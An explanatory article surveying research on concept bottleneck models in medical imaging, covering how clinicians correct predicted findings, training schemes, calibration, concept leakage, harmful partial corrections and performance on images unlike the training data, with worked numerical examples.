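# Concept-based AI models, human uncertainty and expert correction in medical diagnosis

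## How a concept bottleneck model works and how a person corrects it

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that reaches a diagnosis in two stages. It first estimates which of a fixed list of findings are present in an image, such as an X-ray. It then computes the diagnosis from those estimates alone. Researchers call the findings concepts, meaning human-readable properties of the input, and the final answer the label. The label may be a disease or a severity grade, though in much of the research it is a bird species.

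A CBM reads a knee X-ray from a patient with suspected osteoarthritis and outputs "joint space narrowing: present", "bone spurs: absent" and a mild grade. The radiologist sees a spur on the same film, so she can change "bone spurs" to present and check what grade follows. With an ordinary image classifier, which goes from pixels to grade with no readable step in between, she could only accept or overrule the grade. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) starts from a similar case. Face and animal recognition systems used the idea in 2009, but end-to-end neural networks became more accurate than those early versions. The 2020 paper showed that a modern network with a bottleneck could be about as accurate as an end-to-end one.

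A doctor should sometimes overrule the model's grade directly instead of correcting a finding. But *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs et al., 2024) notes that findings and diagnosis may be linked by nonlinear relationships the doctor does not know, so she can be right about a finding and still need help working out what it implies. A correction can be judged by the model's accuracy afterwards, the accuracy of the person working with the model, or the effect on the patient, and one can improve without the others. For example, if a radiologist already knows the right grade, correcting a finding may lead the model to the same grade, which improves the model's score but changes nothing for her or the patient.

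### The two parts and how to train them

In a concept bottleneck model, x is the image, c = (c1, ..., ck) are its k concepts and y is the label. The concept predictor g maps the image to estimated concepts, ĉ = g(x), and the label predictor f maps those estimates to a predicted label, ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x)). The k numbers in ĉ are the only information about the image that f receives, which is why the model is called a "bottleneck". Koh and colleagues built theirs by resizing one layer of a standard network to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for each unit that differs from the annotated value of its concept. Training therefore requires images annotated with both the concepts and the label, though the trained model needs only the image.

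A person can correct a concept bottleneck model's diagnosis by editing the findings because the model computes the diagnosis from the findings and nothing else. A network trained to output findings and diagnosis side by side could show the same list on a screen, but editing the list would not change the diagnosis, which does not depend on it. If a network computes the diagnosis from the findings plus a direct path from the image, an edit has some effect, but the direct path may still carry the old evidence about the finding that the person corrected.

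There are three standard ways to fit f and g. Let L_C measure the error on a concept and L_Y the error on the label, with i running over training images and j over concepts:

```
Independent:  g = argmin  Σ_i Σ_j L_C( g_j(x_i), c_ij )
              f = argmin  Σ_i L_Y( f(c_i), y_i )

Sequential:   g as above, then held fixed
              f = argmin  Σ_i L_Y( f(g(x_i)), y_i )

Joint:        f, g = argmin  Σ_i [ L_Y( f(g(x_i)), y_i )
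                                   + λ Σ_j L_C( g_j(x_i), c_ij ) ]
```

In independent training, f learns from the annotated concepts, which are assumed to be correct, so a correction gives it the kind of value it trained on. Without corrections, f receives estimated probabilities, which *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes as having a different distribution from the true concept values used in training. On knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that the independent model was less accurate without corrections, with a typical error of 0.435 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.418 for the sequential and joint models. When they replaced all ten concepts with the annotated values, the independent model was the most accurate.

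Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's outputs, including its mistakes. Suppose g consistently underrates bone spurs, so that a film with an obvious spur gets 0.3. Then f can learn to give 0.3 a lot of weight. This improves the uncorrected predictions but causes a problem when a radiologist corrects the value to 1, because f has had little or no training on that value.

In joint training, the label error also changes the concepts. The constant λ sets how much the concept error counts. With a very large λ, the result resembles sequential training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose "bone spur" unit may have nothing to do with bone spurs, so even a correct edit can make the diagnosis worse. With λ in a reasonable range, joint training can improve accuracy. On bird photographs, it misclassified 19.9% of images, compared with 24.0% for independent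 training and 17.5% for a standard network with no concepts.

So the choice depends on how often someone will be there to correct the model, and the model's accuracy without corrections is a poor guide to which option to choose. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built models for people to edit and trained the two parts independently.

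### Binary values, probabilities and vectors

Annotators usually mark a concept as present (1) or absent (0). The concept predictor uses a sigmoid function to output a score between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the concept is present. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) distinguish Boolean CBMs, which round this score to 0 or 1 before f uses it, from "fuzzy" CBMs, which leave it unrounded. Keeping the probability preserves the difference between 0.51 and 0.99, which rounding discards, and lets a person who is unsure express that uncertainty. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) observe that because a correction already replaces a probability, the person can enter a probability of their own.

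Entering a correction is less straightforward in some models than in others. Many classifiers pass f a raw score called the logit, the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If a concept is certainly present, p is 1 and the logit is infinite, so there is no number to type in. Koh and colleagues instead used the 95th percentile of the logits in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they fed f probabilities instead of logits, the joint model's error on birds rose from 19.9% to 22.4% before any correction, though corrections then worked better. Other concepts are grades. Joint space narrowing in the knee data has several levels, the model predicts a rescaled grade, and the radiologist replaces one grade with another. A value between two levels would describe the severity of the narrowing, not the radiologist's certainty about it.

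Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector as well as a probability. For every image, the network computes two vectors per concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p, and passes f the mixture p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻. To correct a concept from 0.1 to present, the person sets p to 1 and the mixture becomes v⁺. Training includes random corrections of this kind (with probability 0.25 per concept in the main experiments) so that f learns to respond to them. The vectors can carry more information than a probability alone, which helps most where the list of concepts is too short to determine the label, as is likely in medicine. An ordinary CBM must give two patients with identical concept values the same diagnosis, but a CEM can give them different ones because its vectors also depend on the image.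 For the same reason, a clinician who corrects p controls only part of what f receives, and she can't check the rest because it doesn't correspond to any named concept.

### Correcting a concept, with numbers

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a person's value and recomputes the label. It goes as follows:

1. The concept predictor g computes ĉ from the image, f computes ŷ from ĉ, and the clinician sees both.
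2. She compares the concepts with the image and picks one to change.
3. Her value overwrites that entry of ĉ. The other entries stay as they were.
4. The label predictor f runs again on the edited list and gives a new ŷ. The image plays no further part.

Suppose a model for knee osteoarthritis uses three concepts: bone spurs (c1), joint space narrowing (c2) and sclerosis, a hardening of the bone next to the joint (c3). Let f be a logistic regression with invented weights:

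logit = −3 + 2.5·c1 + 2·c2 + c3

The concept predictor gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). The logit is −3 + 0.5 + 1.8 + 0.5 = −0.2, and the sigmoid 1 / (1 + e^0.2) turns this into a 0.45 probability of disease. The radiologist now looks at the film for spurs.

| Her answer on bone spurs | c1 | Logit | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| "Present" | 1 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
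| "Probably, 60%" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| "Absent" | 0 | −0.7 | 0.33 |

The third row shows an uncertain intervention, in which the person gives a probability instead of "present" or "absent". If she thinks a spur is probably present but the software accepts only yes or no, she has to choose between 0.86 and 0.33.

The effect of a correction depends on the concept's weight and on the difference between the old and new values. If she had confirmed joint space narrowing instead, c2 would have risen from 0.9 to 1 and the probability from 0.45 to 0.50. When f is linear, one can read this effect from the weights. Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network as the label predictor for knees, and in such a network the effect of one correction can depend on the values of all the other concepts.

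Step 3 is simplified in that correcting one concept in a standard CBM doesn't change its estimates of the others. Spurs and narrowing tend to occur together, so confirming a spur should raise the estimate of narrowing, but it doesn't. The problem is obvious when concepts exclude each other, so researchers correct those concepts as a group. For example, marking a wing as red also marks it as not black. Corrections also don't change the model's weights, so the same error can recur with the next patient. Koh and colleagues list learning from corrections as an open question.

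An intervention in this sense is an edit to a number inside the model. Its effect on the diagnosis does not show what would happen if someone treated the finding. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling in the knee may predict arthritis well without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve the diagnosis, even though producing swelling in a healthy knee would not give anyone arthritis.

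### The datasets, and why so many of them show birds

Four datasets recur in this research.

The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of people who have osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, with a severity grade as the label and ten graded findings as concepts. Two radiologists graded the severity of each X-ray, with a procedure for settling larger disagreements, but only one reader graded each finding, except for joint space narrowing.

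CheXpert (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients. A rule-based program extracted 14 observations from the written reports and marked each as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. CBM studies usually take "No Finding" as the label and the other 13 observations as concepts. This is an odd diagnostic task because the program assigned "No Finding" when it had marked no pathology as positive or uncertain.

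*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 3,230 skin photographs labelled with 48 concepts from the standard vocabulary of dermatology, such as "plaque", "scale" and "erosion", plus 656 images from a second collection. One dermatologist did the main labelling, and independent validators agreed with the labels 94% of the time. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) introduces a successor, SkinLex, which is five times larger. SkinLex keeps the same concept vocabulary but relies partly on a language model to extract concepts from text that experts wrote.

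The bird dataset is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Caltech (2011) lists 312 binary attributes per image. Most studies use 112 of them, following Koh and colleagues, who found the original annotations noisy. Each annotation came from one crowdworker with no expertise in birds. Koh and colleagues smoothed the annotations by majority vote within each species, so if more than half the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, all of them are given that label. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species.

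*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020. CUB appeared in 72 of them, far more than the medical datasets SkinCon (15), CheXpert (7) and OAI (6). Yet much of the motivation for these models comes from medicine, and the survey's own opening example is melanoma.

Cost explains most of this. Annotating m concepts costs m times as much as annotating one, and Skirzyński and colleagues call the shortage of annotated data the main barrier to using these models. Recognising "telangiectasia" (small, visibly widened blood vessels) takes a dermatologist, whereas anyone can name the colour of a wing. Access also matters, because Koh and colleagues could put their bird experiments online in runnable form but could not redistribute the knee data, which researchers have to apply for. Habit probably explains the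 rest, since Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, Collins and colleagues and Laguna and colleagues all reused the 2020 preparation of CUB.

Identifying birds is an easy test for corrections. After the majority vote, all birds of a species in the training data share one list of concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treat the 112 concepts as a complete description of the task, so a person who corrects enough of them has nearly identified the species. But two patients with the same osteoarthritis grade can have different findings. Skirzyński and colleagues also class CUB, the bird dataset, among those with no well-defined use case, because no practical decision depends on correcting a bird's attributes.

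### Calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

Calibration is how closely the probabilities stated by a model or a person match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated for bone spurs, about 80% of the films to which it gives a probability of 0.8 show a spur. The same definition applies to a radiologist who says "80%" on many films.

The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

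ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | observed frequency in b − mean stated probability in b |

Suppose a model gives 100 films a 0.8 probability of showing a spur, and 70 of them do. It gives another 300 films a probability of 0.1, and 45 of them (15%) show one. The gaps between the predicted and observed rates are 0.10 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the films gives an ECE of 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0625. For tasks with many classes, researchers commonly compare the model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is right.

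Calibration has to be read together with accuracy, because a model can have a low ECE without being useful. In this example 115 of the 400 films show a spur, so a model that gave every patient a probability of 0.29 would have an ECE close to zero but would give the radiologist no information about the particular film she is reading. ECE also depends on the choice of bins.

A stated probability also doesn't identify the source of the doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the case itself. Dermatologists call a raised lesion wider than 1 cm a plaque if it is less than 1 cm high and a nodule if it is higher. A photograph taken from straight above, with no scale, may not show the height, and then an expert could not tell the two apart any better than a beginner. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge or, in a model, of training data. A general practitioner may hesitate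 over telangiectasia in a clear photograph because she has rarely had to identify it. The concept predictor can also have seen too few examples. In SkinCon, 26 of the 48 concepts have fewer than 50 example images in the main collection, and Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 available knee findings because positive examples were too rare to learn from.

A more experienced reader or more training images can reduce epistemic uncertainty. Neither would help with the lesion of unknown height; someone would have to take another photograph or examine the patient. Anyone in the room with the patient could find out the height, so the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what information one treats as fixed.

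Existing medical annotations rarely distinguish between these things. In CheXpert's training data, the program marked consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) as uncertain in 12.8% of studies and as positive in 6.8%. According to Irvin and colleagues, an uncertain mark can reflect a radiologist's doubt about the diagnosis or an ambiguity in the report, such as "heart size is stable", which leaves unclear whether the heart is enlarged. For a validation set of 200 studies, they had three radiologists label findings directly as "present", "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" or "absent". They merged these four answers into two before taking a majority vote, so the reference standard for that set does not show which findings the radiologists doubted.

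## Simulations with an expert who is always right, and why some corrections fail

Most studies of how well corrections work use a program, called an oracle, instead of a human expert. The program replaces the model's prediction for a concept with the annotated value from the dataset and recomputes the label. It simulates a perfect expert, who always supplies the annotated value and never expresses uncertainty.

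### The founding experiment

Koh and colleagues ran this simulation on knee X-rays and bird photos in 2020. The knee test set had 11,320 observations from 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not used in training. The program corrected concepts in the same order for every patient. The researchers chose that order by correcting each concept alone in separate validation data and ranking the concepts by how much the predicted grade improved. Correcting the top two concepts cut the typical error (root mean squared error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

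For birds, the program corrected randomly chosen groups of related attributes. When a body part wasn't visible in the photograph, the program entered "absent" instead of the species' usual value. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups, probably because many of them were irrelevant to the bird in question.

The gains depended on how the researchers trained the model. They plotted the errors after correction as curves, so the table describes those results in words.

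| Training scheme | Knee error before | Knee error with all ten concepts corrected | Bird error before | Effect of corrections on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | Lowest of the three | 24.0% | Largest improvement |
| Sequential | 0.418 | Higher than independent | 24.3% | Smaller improvement |
| Joint | 0.418 | Higher than independent | 19.9% | No improvement |

The joint model was the best of the three at identifying birds on its own, but corrections did not help it. Koh and colleagues suspected that this was partly because corrections had to be entered as logits. Two further results on knees are harder to explain by the input format. When they trained a joint model with a very low weight on concept error (λ = 0.01), true corrections made its grades slightly worse. When they replaced the small neural network that served as label predictor with a single linear layer, corrections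 helped less, although the two versions had been about equally accurate beforehand. The researchers could not explain why.

Two features of the knee data also make corrections more effective. First, radiologists use these same findings to assign the severity grade, so a model with the right findings already has most of what it needs. Second, apart from joint space narrowing, readers assessed the findings only in participants who had reached the usual threshold for osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. When the program "corrects" bone spurs to absent in a participant whose zeros were filled in, the correction may indicate that nobody ever graded that person's knees as arthritic, even if no reader looked for spurs. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from this.

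### Breast ultrasound, skin lesions and chest X-rays

Researchers have since run similar simulations on other medical images. In the three cases below, the corrections came from stored annotations, and no clinician used the model.

Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues built a model using 8,854 images from 994 women in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (2024). Its concepts are the five properties that radiologists use to describe a breast mass: shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern and posterior features (how the tissue behind the mass appears). One breast radiologist annotated these concepts. The cancer labels come from a tumour registry, so unlike the knee grade, they are not defined by the findings.

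The program corrected only the concepts the model got wrong. A "minimal" correction changed the concept's score so that the right answer had a probability of 0.51, while a "maximal" one raised that probability to 0.99. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen cancerous lesion above a randomly chosen non-cancerous one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

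| Label predictor | No correction | Corrected to 0.51 | Corrected to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Nonlinear | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| Nonlinear, with one extra unnamed unit | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

Giving the model the right answer with near certainty was worse than giving it nothing. According to Bunnell and colleagues, a likely reason is that the label predictor was trained on the concept predictor's less extreme scores, so a value of 0.99 fell outside the range it had learned from. The 0.51 in the middle column was the smallest change that flipped the answer and did not represent anyone's uncertainty, so that column is not evidence for letting people enter probabilities. The benefit is also small. An ordinary model without concepts scored 0.850 under the same conditions, but under a stricter rule for matching detected lesions to annotated ones it scored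 0.876, compared with 0.885 for the best corrected model.

For skin lesions, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, replaced both halves of the model with existing systems. One system compares the image with the names of the concepts and lists those that seem present. A language model then reads the list as text and answers "melanoma" or "nevus" (a mole). To simulate a clinician, they replaced all the predicted concepts with the annotated ones. Their 2024 preprint gives the results as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on moles:

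| Language model | PH² | Derm7pt | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMed-Llama3 (medical) | 64.3% → 75.3% | 60.5% → 81.1% | 61.0% → 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B (general) | 67.2% → 73.4% | 67.9% → 72.6% | 53.5% → 58.0% |

Both language models received the same corrected findings, yet on Derm7pt one gained about 20 points and the other less than 5. The value of a correction therefore depends heavily on how well the label predictor uses it. Mistral-7B did little better than chance on HAM10000 even when every finding was correct. On PH², the researchers' best system reached 85.1% without corrections, well above either corrected result, because it used a different concept predictor with its own list of concepts and one worked example in the prompt. A better concept list and predictor can help more than correcting a poor predictor's output.

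Laguna and colleagues took up chest X-rays and asked whether people could correct an ordinary neural network, one that nobody had built around concepts. They first defined what they wanted to measure. Intervenability is the average drop in the label error L_Y when someone replaces the concept values:

intervenability = E[ L_Y(ŷ, y) − L_Y(ŷ′, y) ]

Here ŷ is the prediction before the correction and ŷ′ the prediction after it. The average is over cases and the corrections a user might make, which the experimenter has to specify. A positive value means corrections help. The experimenter could assume a perfect expert who corrects a random set of concepts, but the definition would work equally well with real people's answers.

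An ordinary network has no unit for "pleural effusion", so a user can't overwrite one. Laguna and colleagues worked around this in three steps:

1. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the concepts from the activations of one of the network's inner layers.
2. When the user enters new concept values, an optimiser looks for activations that are close to the original ones but from which the probe would read the user's values.
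3. The rest of the network runs on the edited activations and gives a new label.

Laguna and colleagues then fine-tuned the layers after the edit so that the new labels would be accurate. This requires concept annotations for only a small validation set. On two large collections of chest X-rays, corrections did not help the untuned networks. After fine-tuning, the networks responded better to corrections than a CBM did. CBMs made by attaching concepts to an already trained network improved a little, did not improve or got worse.

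The "expert" in this experiment was a program that extracted findings from written reports, and the researchers left out cases it had marked as uncertain. The label was "No Finding", which, at least in CheXpert, largely restates the concepts, so a perfect expert who fills in the whole list has more or less given the model the answer. This makes it informative that the untuned networks still failed to benefit from the corrections.

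### Leakage

When an accurate correction makes the diagnosis worse, it is often because the concept score carried information about the label beyond what the named concept means. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a knee model has a single concept, bone spurs, and its label predictor reports disease whenever the spur score is above 0.3.

| Knee | Spur on the film? | Spur score | Model reports | Truth |
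|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.05 | No disease | No disease |
| B (narrowed joint space) | No | 0.45 | Disease | Disease |
| C | Yes | 0.90 | Disease | Disease |

If scores above 0.5 count as "present", the model is right about both spurs and the disease in all three knees. But it has learned to raise the spur score slightly when the joint space is narrow, because narrowing predicts disease and has no separate entry on the list of concepts. When a radiologist sees no spur in knee B and enters "absent", the score drops from 0.45 to 0. This removes the evidence of narrowing, and the model wrongly reports a healthy knee even though the radiologist's entry was correct.

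Following earlier work, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. Task leakage means that a concept's representation carries more information about the label than the true concept does, or I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y). Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Inter-concept leakage means that the representation carries more information about other concepts than the true concept does. Knee B has both, because the spur score reveals the narrowing and, through it, the disease. Leakage can also occur through a side channel, a direct path from the image to the label predictor, such as the unnamed unit in the ultrasound model.

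Joint training encourages leakage because the label error also shapes the concept scores. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes that the results depend strongly on λ. Consistent with this, Koh and colleagues' knee model with λ = 0.01 got worse under correction, and they described its concepts as poorly aligned with the true ones.

If corrections make a model less accurate, that alone doesn't show that leakage is the cause, because the model could also have learned a concept from wrong annotations. Skirzyński and colleagues used synthetic data to separate the two explanations. They generated pictures of two types of fictional robots, Glorps and Drents, which differ in body parts such as the shape of the feet and whether they have knees. The researchers wrote the rule that determines a robot's type from its body parts, so they knew the true value of every concept and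 how much it should count. A "label-free" CBM, which gets its concept labels from an automatic image-and-text model, classified 71.9% of robots correctly. After a perfect expert corrected every concept the model was uncertain about, accuracy fell to 53.6%, not much better than guessing.

They then "corrected" the model with its own scores, each rounded to 0 or 1. Accuracy still fell by about as much as with the true values. Faulty annotations cannot explain this loss, because rounding adds no information and reverses none of the model's answers. The model had therefore been relying on the exact size of its scores, like the 0.45 for knee B, and any correction to 0 or 1 would have destroyed that information. With concepts chosen and labelled by hand, true values helped more than the model's own rounded scores did.

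### Missing concepts

In the same benchmark, corrections had a limit that did not depend on how the model encodes its scores. The robots' feet come in ten shapes, five pointed and five flat, and foot shape affects a robot's type only by being pointed or flat. Skirzyński and colleagues trained the models on images with six of the ten shapes. They built one concept list from the true rule and another from what annotators would write down after seeing those images, with a separate entry for each of the six shapes.

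| | CBM, true list | CBM, annotators' list | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before corrections | 84.5% | 77.6% | 88% |
| After a perfect expert's corrections | 92.0% | 85.7% | – |

In the test images, 40% of the robots had a foot shape that was not in the training set. With the annotators' list, the expert could only answer "absent" to all six foot entries for such a robot. Each answer was true, but together they did not show whether the feet were pointed. Even after the expert corrected every concept, the model using this list classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. With the true list, the figures were 91% and 93%. A medical list compiled at one clinic could fail in the same way on patients with a finding that never came up there.

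More elaborate models did not solve the problem. The vectors in the concept embedding model did contain information about the shape of the unfamiliar feet, because a separate classifier that Skirzyński and colleagues trained on robots with those feet could identify the shape from the vectors with 99% accuracy. When they trained such a classifier only on familiar feet, its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones ranged from 30% to 90%. The label predictor is like this second classifier, since it was also trained only on familiar feet.

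A concept can also be on the model's list but have no effect on its prediction. The benchmark's concept predictor did no better than chance at telling whether a robot had knees. When the researchers prevented the label predictor from giving knees a negative weight, as a practitioner might, the weight became zero. Ignoring this uninformative score made the model more accurate before corrections, but it also removed the benefit of correcting the concept where a person could have helped most. Correcting every concept then gained 1 to 2 points instead of about 8. Someone who had compared the models only before corrections would have chosen the wrong one.

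### Correlated concepts and partial corrections

Simulations often report what happens after the expert has corrected everything, but a busy radiologist will check one or two findings. A partly corrected list can be worse than the original one. Take the three-concept knee model from the earlier example, with

logit = −3 + 2.5·c1 + 2·c2 + c3

for bone spurs, joint space narrowing and sclerosis. A patient with osteoarthritis has spurs and sclerosis but no narrowing. The model has underrated the spurs and overrated the narrowing, and the radiologist starts with the narrowing.

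| Step | Values (c1, c2, c3) | Logit | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | (0.3, 0.9, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Narrowing corrected to absent | (0.3, 0, 0.5) | −1.75 | 0.15 |
| Spurs corrected to present | (1, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sclerosis corrected to present | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

Two mistakes had been cancelling each other out, and she corrected one of them. If she stops there, her accurate correction turns a borderline result into a reassuring one, even though the model has no concept leakage and no missing concepts.

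Half-corrected lists cause more trouble when concepts are correlated. If spurs and narrowing nearly always occur together in the training data, the label predictor was trained on few lists in which one is certain and the other close to zero. Overwriting one score produces such a list, and a nonlinear label predictor may respond to it unexpectedly. Mistakes can also be correlated. An underexposed film may lower the scores for several findings at once, and correcting one score leaves the others unchanged. Some later models adjust related concepts when one is corrected.

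On the robot benchmark, correcting only a few concepts made one model less accurate. ECBM, which trains concept detection and label prediction together, classified 87.3% of robots correctly before any correction when it had the true concept list. Its accuracy fell to 85.0% after a perfect expert corrected at most one concept per robot, and was 85.4% after at most three. It rose to 91.0% only when the expert corrected all the uncertain concepts. Reporting only the first and last figures would show a gain of nearly four points but omit the loss of about two points for a user who stopped early.

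Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, put a definition on this. Let R_S be the model's average error on the label after a perfect expert has corrected the set of concepts S, and R_∅ the error with no corrections. The harm from correcting S is

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

and the correction is harmful if η(S) is above zero. They speak of endpoint harm when S contains every concept and of partial harm when it contains only some. They would like models to be monotonic, which means that correcting one more concept never raises the average error, whatever the user has already corrected. That is a demanding condition. With ten concepts there are 1,024 possible sets, and a typical correction curve samples only a few of them. It also concerns averages, so a monotonic model could still fail the patient in the table.

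### Images unlike the training data

A hospital that adopts a model will have its own scanners, staining methods and patients, which may differ from those in the training data. A concept bottleneck can reduce the errors these differences cause, even without corrections. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species had its own kind of scenery in training and a different kind in testing. The network without concepts misclassified 62.7% of the test images, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Attributes such as wing colour don't change with the background, and because many species share each attribute, the background was a poor guide to it.

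Medical images often differ between sources in ways that affect the concepts. He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, trained CBMs on one source and tested them on others. On a collection of skin photographs with more varied skin tones and less common diseases, accuracy fell from about 75% to 66% with one network and from 78% to 63% with another. The drop was larger for white blood cells, where a model with 99.8% accuracy on its own source reached 80% on a second source and 37% on a third. The cell bodies were mostly stained blue in the original images but pink in the third source, so the colour scores no longer had the same meaning as in training.

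In an ordinary CBM, correcting the concepts should work well on images from a new scanner, provided that the same findings still point to the same diseases, but the evidence is mixed. He and colleagues write that corrections on medical images from new sources do not consistently improve accuracy. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, however, they describe their own test on skin images, in which accuracy rose with each further correction on both the familiar and the new source. The exception was a model they had fine-tuned on a few images from the new source, labelled only with the diagnosis. Corrections improved its accuracy little or reduced it, as one would expect if fine-tuning had made the concept scores carry general information about the diagnosis.

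Their own remedy needs no retraining. It uses as few as four images per class from the new source to find concepts whose scores have become erratic, then sets the misleading ones to zero and doubles useful ones that have become too weak. On skin images, this raised one model's accuracy from 65.7% to 70.3%. One reviewer objected that after such a shift the displayed concepts are still unreliable and users lose some of their ability to correct the model. In reply, they cited the test on skin images as evidence that corrections still work. There is no such test for the blood cells, where the shift was greatest, because only the skin data have concept annotations for both sources.

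*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) describes a further problem with models that let extra information past the bottleneck. In a concept embedding model, a correction sets the probability of a concept, but the vectors for "present" and "absent" still come from the image. If the image is unlike anything in the training data, those vectors may be meaningless, and they reach the label predictor even after an expert has corrected every concept. The extra information that helps on familiar images can therefore make corrections less effective on unfamiliar ones. Corrections are most needed on unfamiliar images, because the model makes most of its mistakes there. The paper proposes a variant, MixCEM, to address this problem.

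### The dispute over leakage

Given all this, one might want to eliminate leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a position paper by Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, argues that this would be a mistake. Real concept lists are almost never complete, and a strict bottleneck throws away whatever the list leaves out. Leakage is benign, on this view, if the model keeps its accuracy and still responds properly to corrections. As Verghese and colleagues set out the argument, two conditions should secure this. Let X be the image, Y the label, C the true concepts, Ĉ the model's concept scores and Z the extra information that it passes along:

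```
Sufficiency:   I(Y; Z | C)  ≈  I(Y; X | C)
Localisation:  I(Y; C_i | C_-i)  ≈  I(Y; Ĉ_i | Z, Ĉ_-i)
```

Sufficiency means that Z contains all the information in the image about the label beyond what the concepts provide. Localisation means that concept i's contribution to the label is in its own score and not in Z, so overwriting the score replaces that contribution. The knee model with one concept violates localisation because its spur score carries information that belongs in Z. One can encourage sufficiency by training the model to predict the label accurately after all its concepts have been corrected.

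Verghese and colleagues prove that the two conditions are not enough to guarantee that a correction helps. For any rate of concept errors p below one half, they construct a case in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency fails only by the entropy of p, which is about 0.08 bits when p is 1%. Replacing the concept score with its true value can still raise the average squared error by any amount. This can happen because the label predictor learns from the concept scores and the extra information Z together. Suppose Z shows that there is a metal implant on the film, and the spur score is usually wrong on such films. The label predictor can then learn to reverse the score whenever Z signals an implant. If a radiologist replaces the score with the true value, the label predictor reverses that too.

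This proof shows that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. The harm can grow without limit only because squared error has no upper bound, whereas a severity grade from 0 to 3 would cap it. Verghese and colleagues ran experiments that bear more directly on practice. They found more harm where the concept list was less complete. Training for accuracy after full correction reduced the harm at that endpoint but did not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. When they added a penalty for every step at which a further correction raised the error, harmful partial corrections became much rarer and less damaging, and the models stayed about as accurate. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept leakage as necessary for accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, and the later one adds that developers have to train for partial corrections explicitly.

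On the robot benchmark with the annotators' incomplete concept list, the concept embedding model, which leaks by design, was more accurate than the standard CBM both before corrections (85.8% against 77.6%) and after all of them (87.6% against 85.7%). With the true list, the standard CBM was more accurate after corrections, by 92.0% to 89.2%. Medical lists are usually closer to the incomplete one, which favours the defenders of leaky models. But with the incomplete list, corrections added only about 2 points to the leaky model's accuracy, compared with 8 for the standard CBM. The leaky model was better mainly because it depended less on the concepts that a clinician can see and change.

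### What a perfect expert can and cannot establish

Simulating a perfect expert is a good way to test a model. If correcting the model with true values makes its predictions worse, as the 0.99 corrections did in breast ultrasound, a developer can discard that design without recruiting radiologists. Simulations can also compare training schemes under identical corrections, which would be difficult with people because they tire and learn. With synthetic data, researchers can change one thing at a time and trace a failure to its cause. Skirzyński and colleagues expect such a finding to apply to real tasks with the same mechanism, but warn that the accuracies may be too optimistic.

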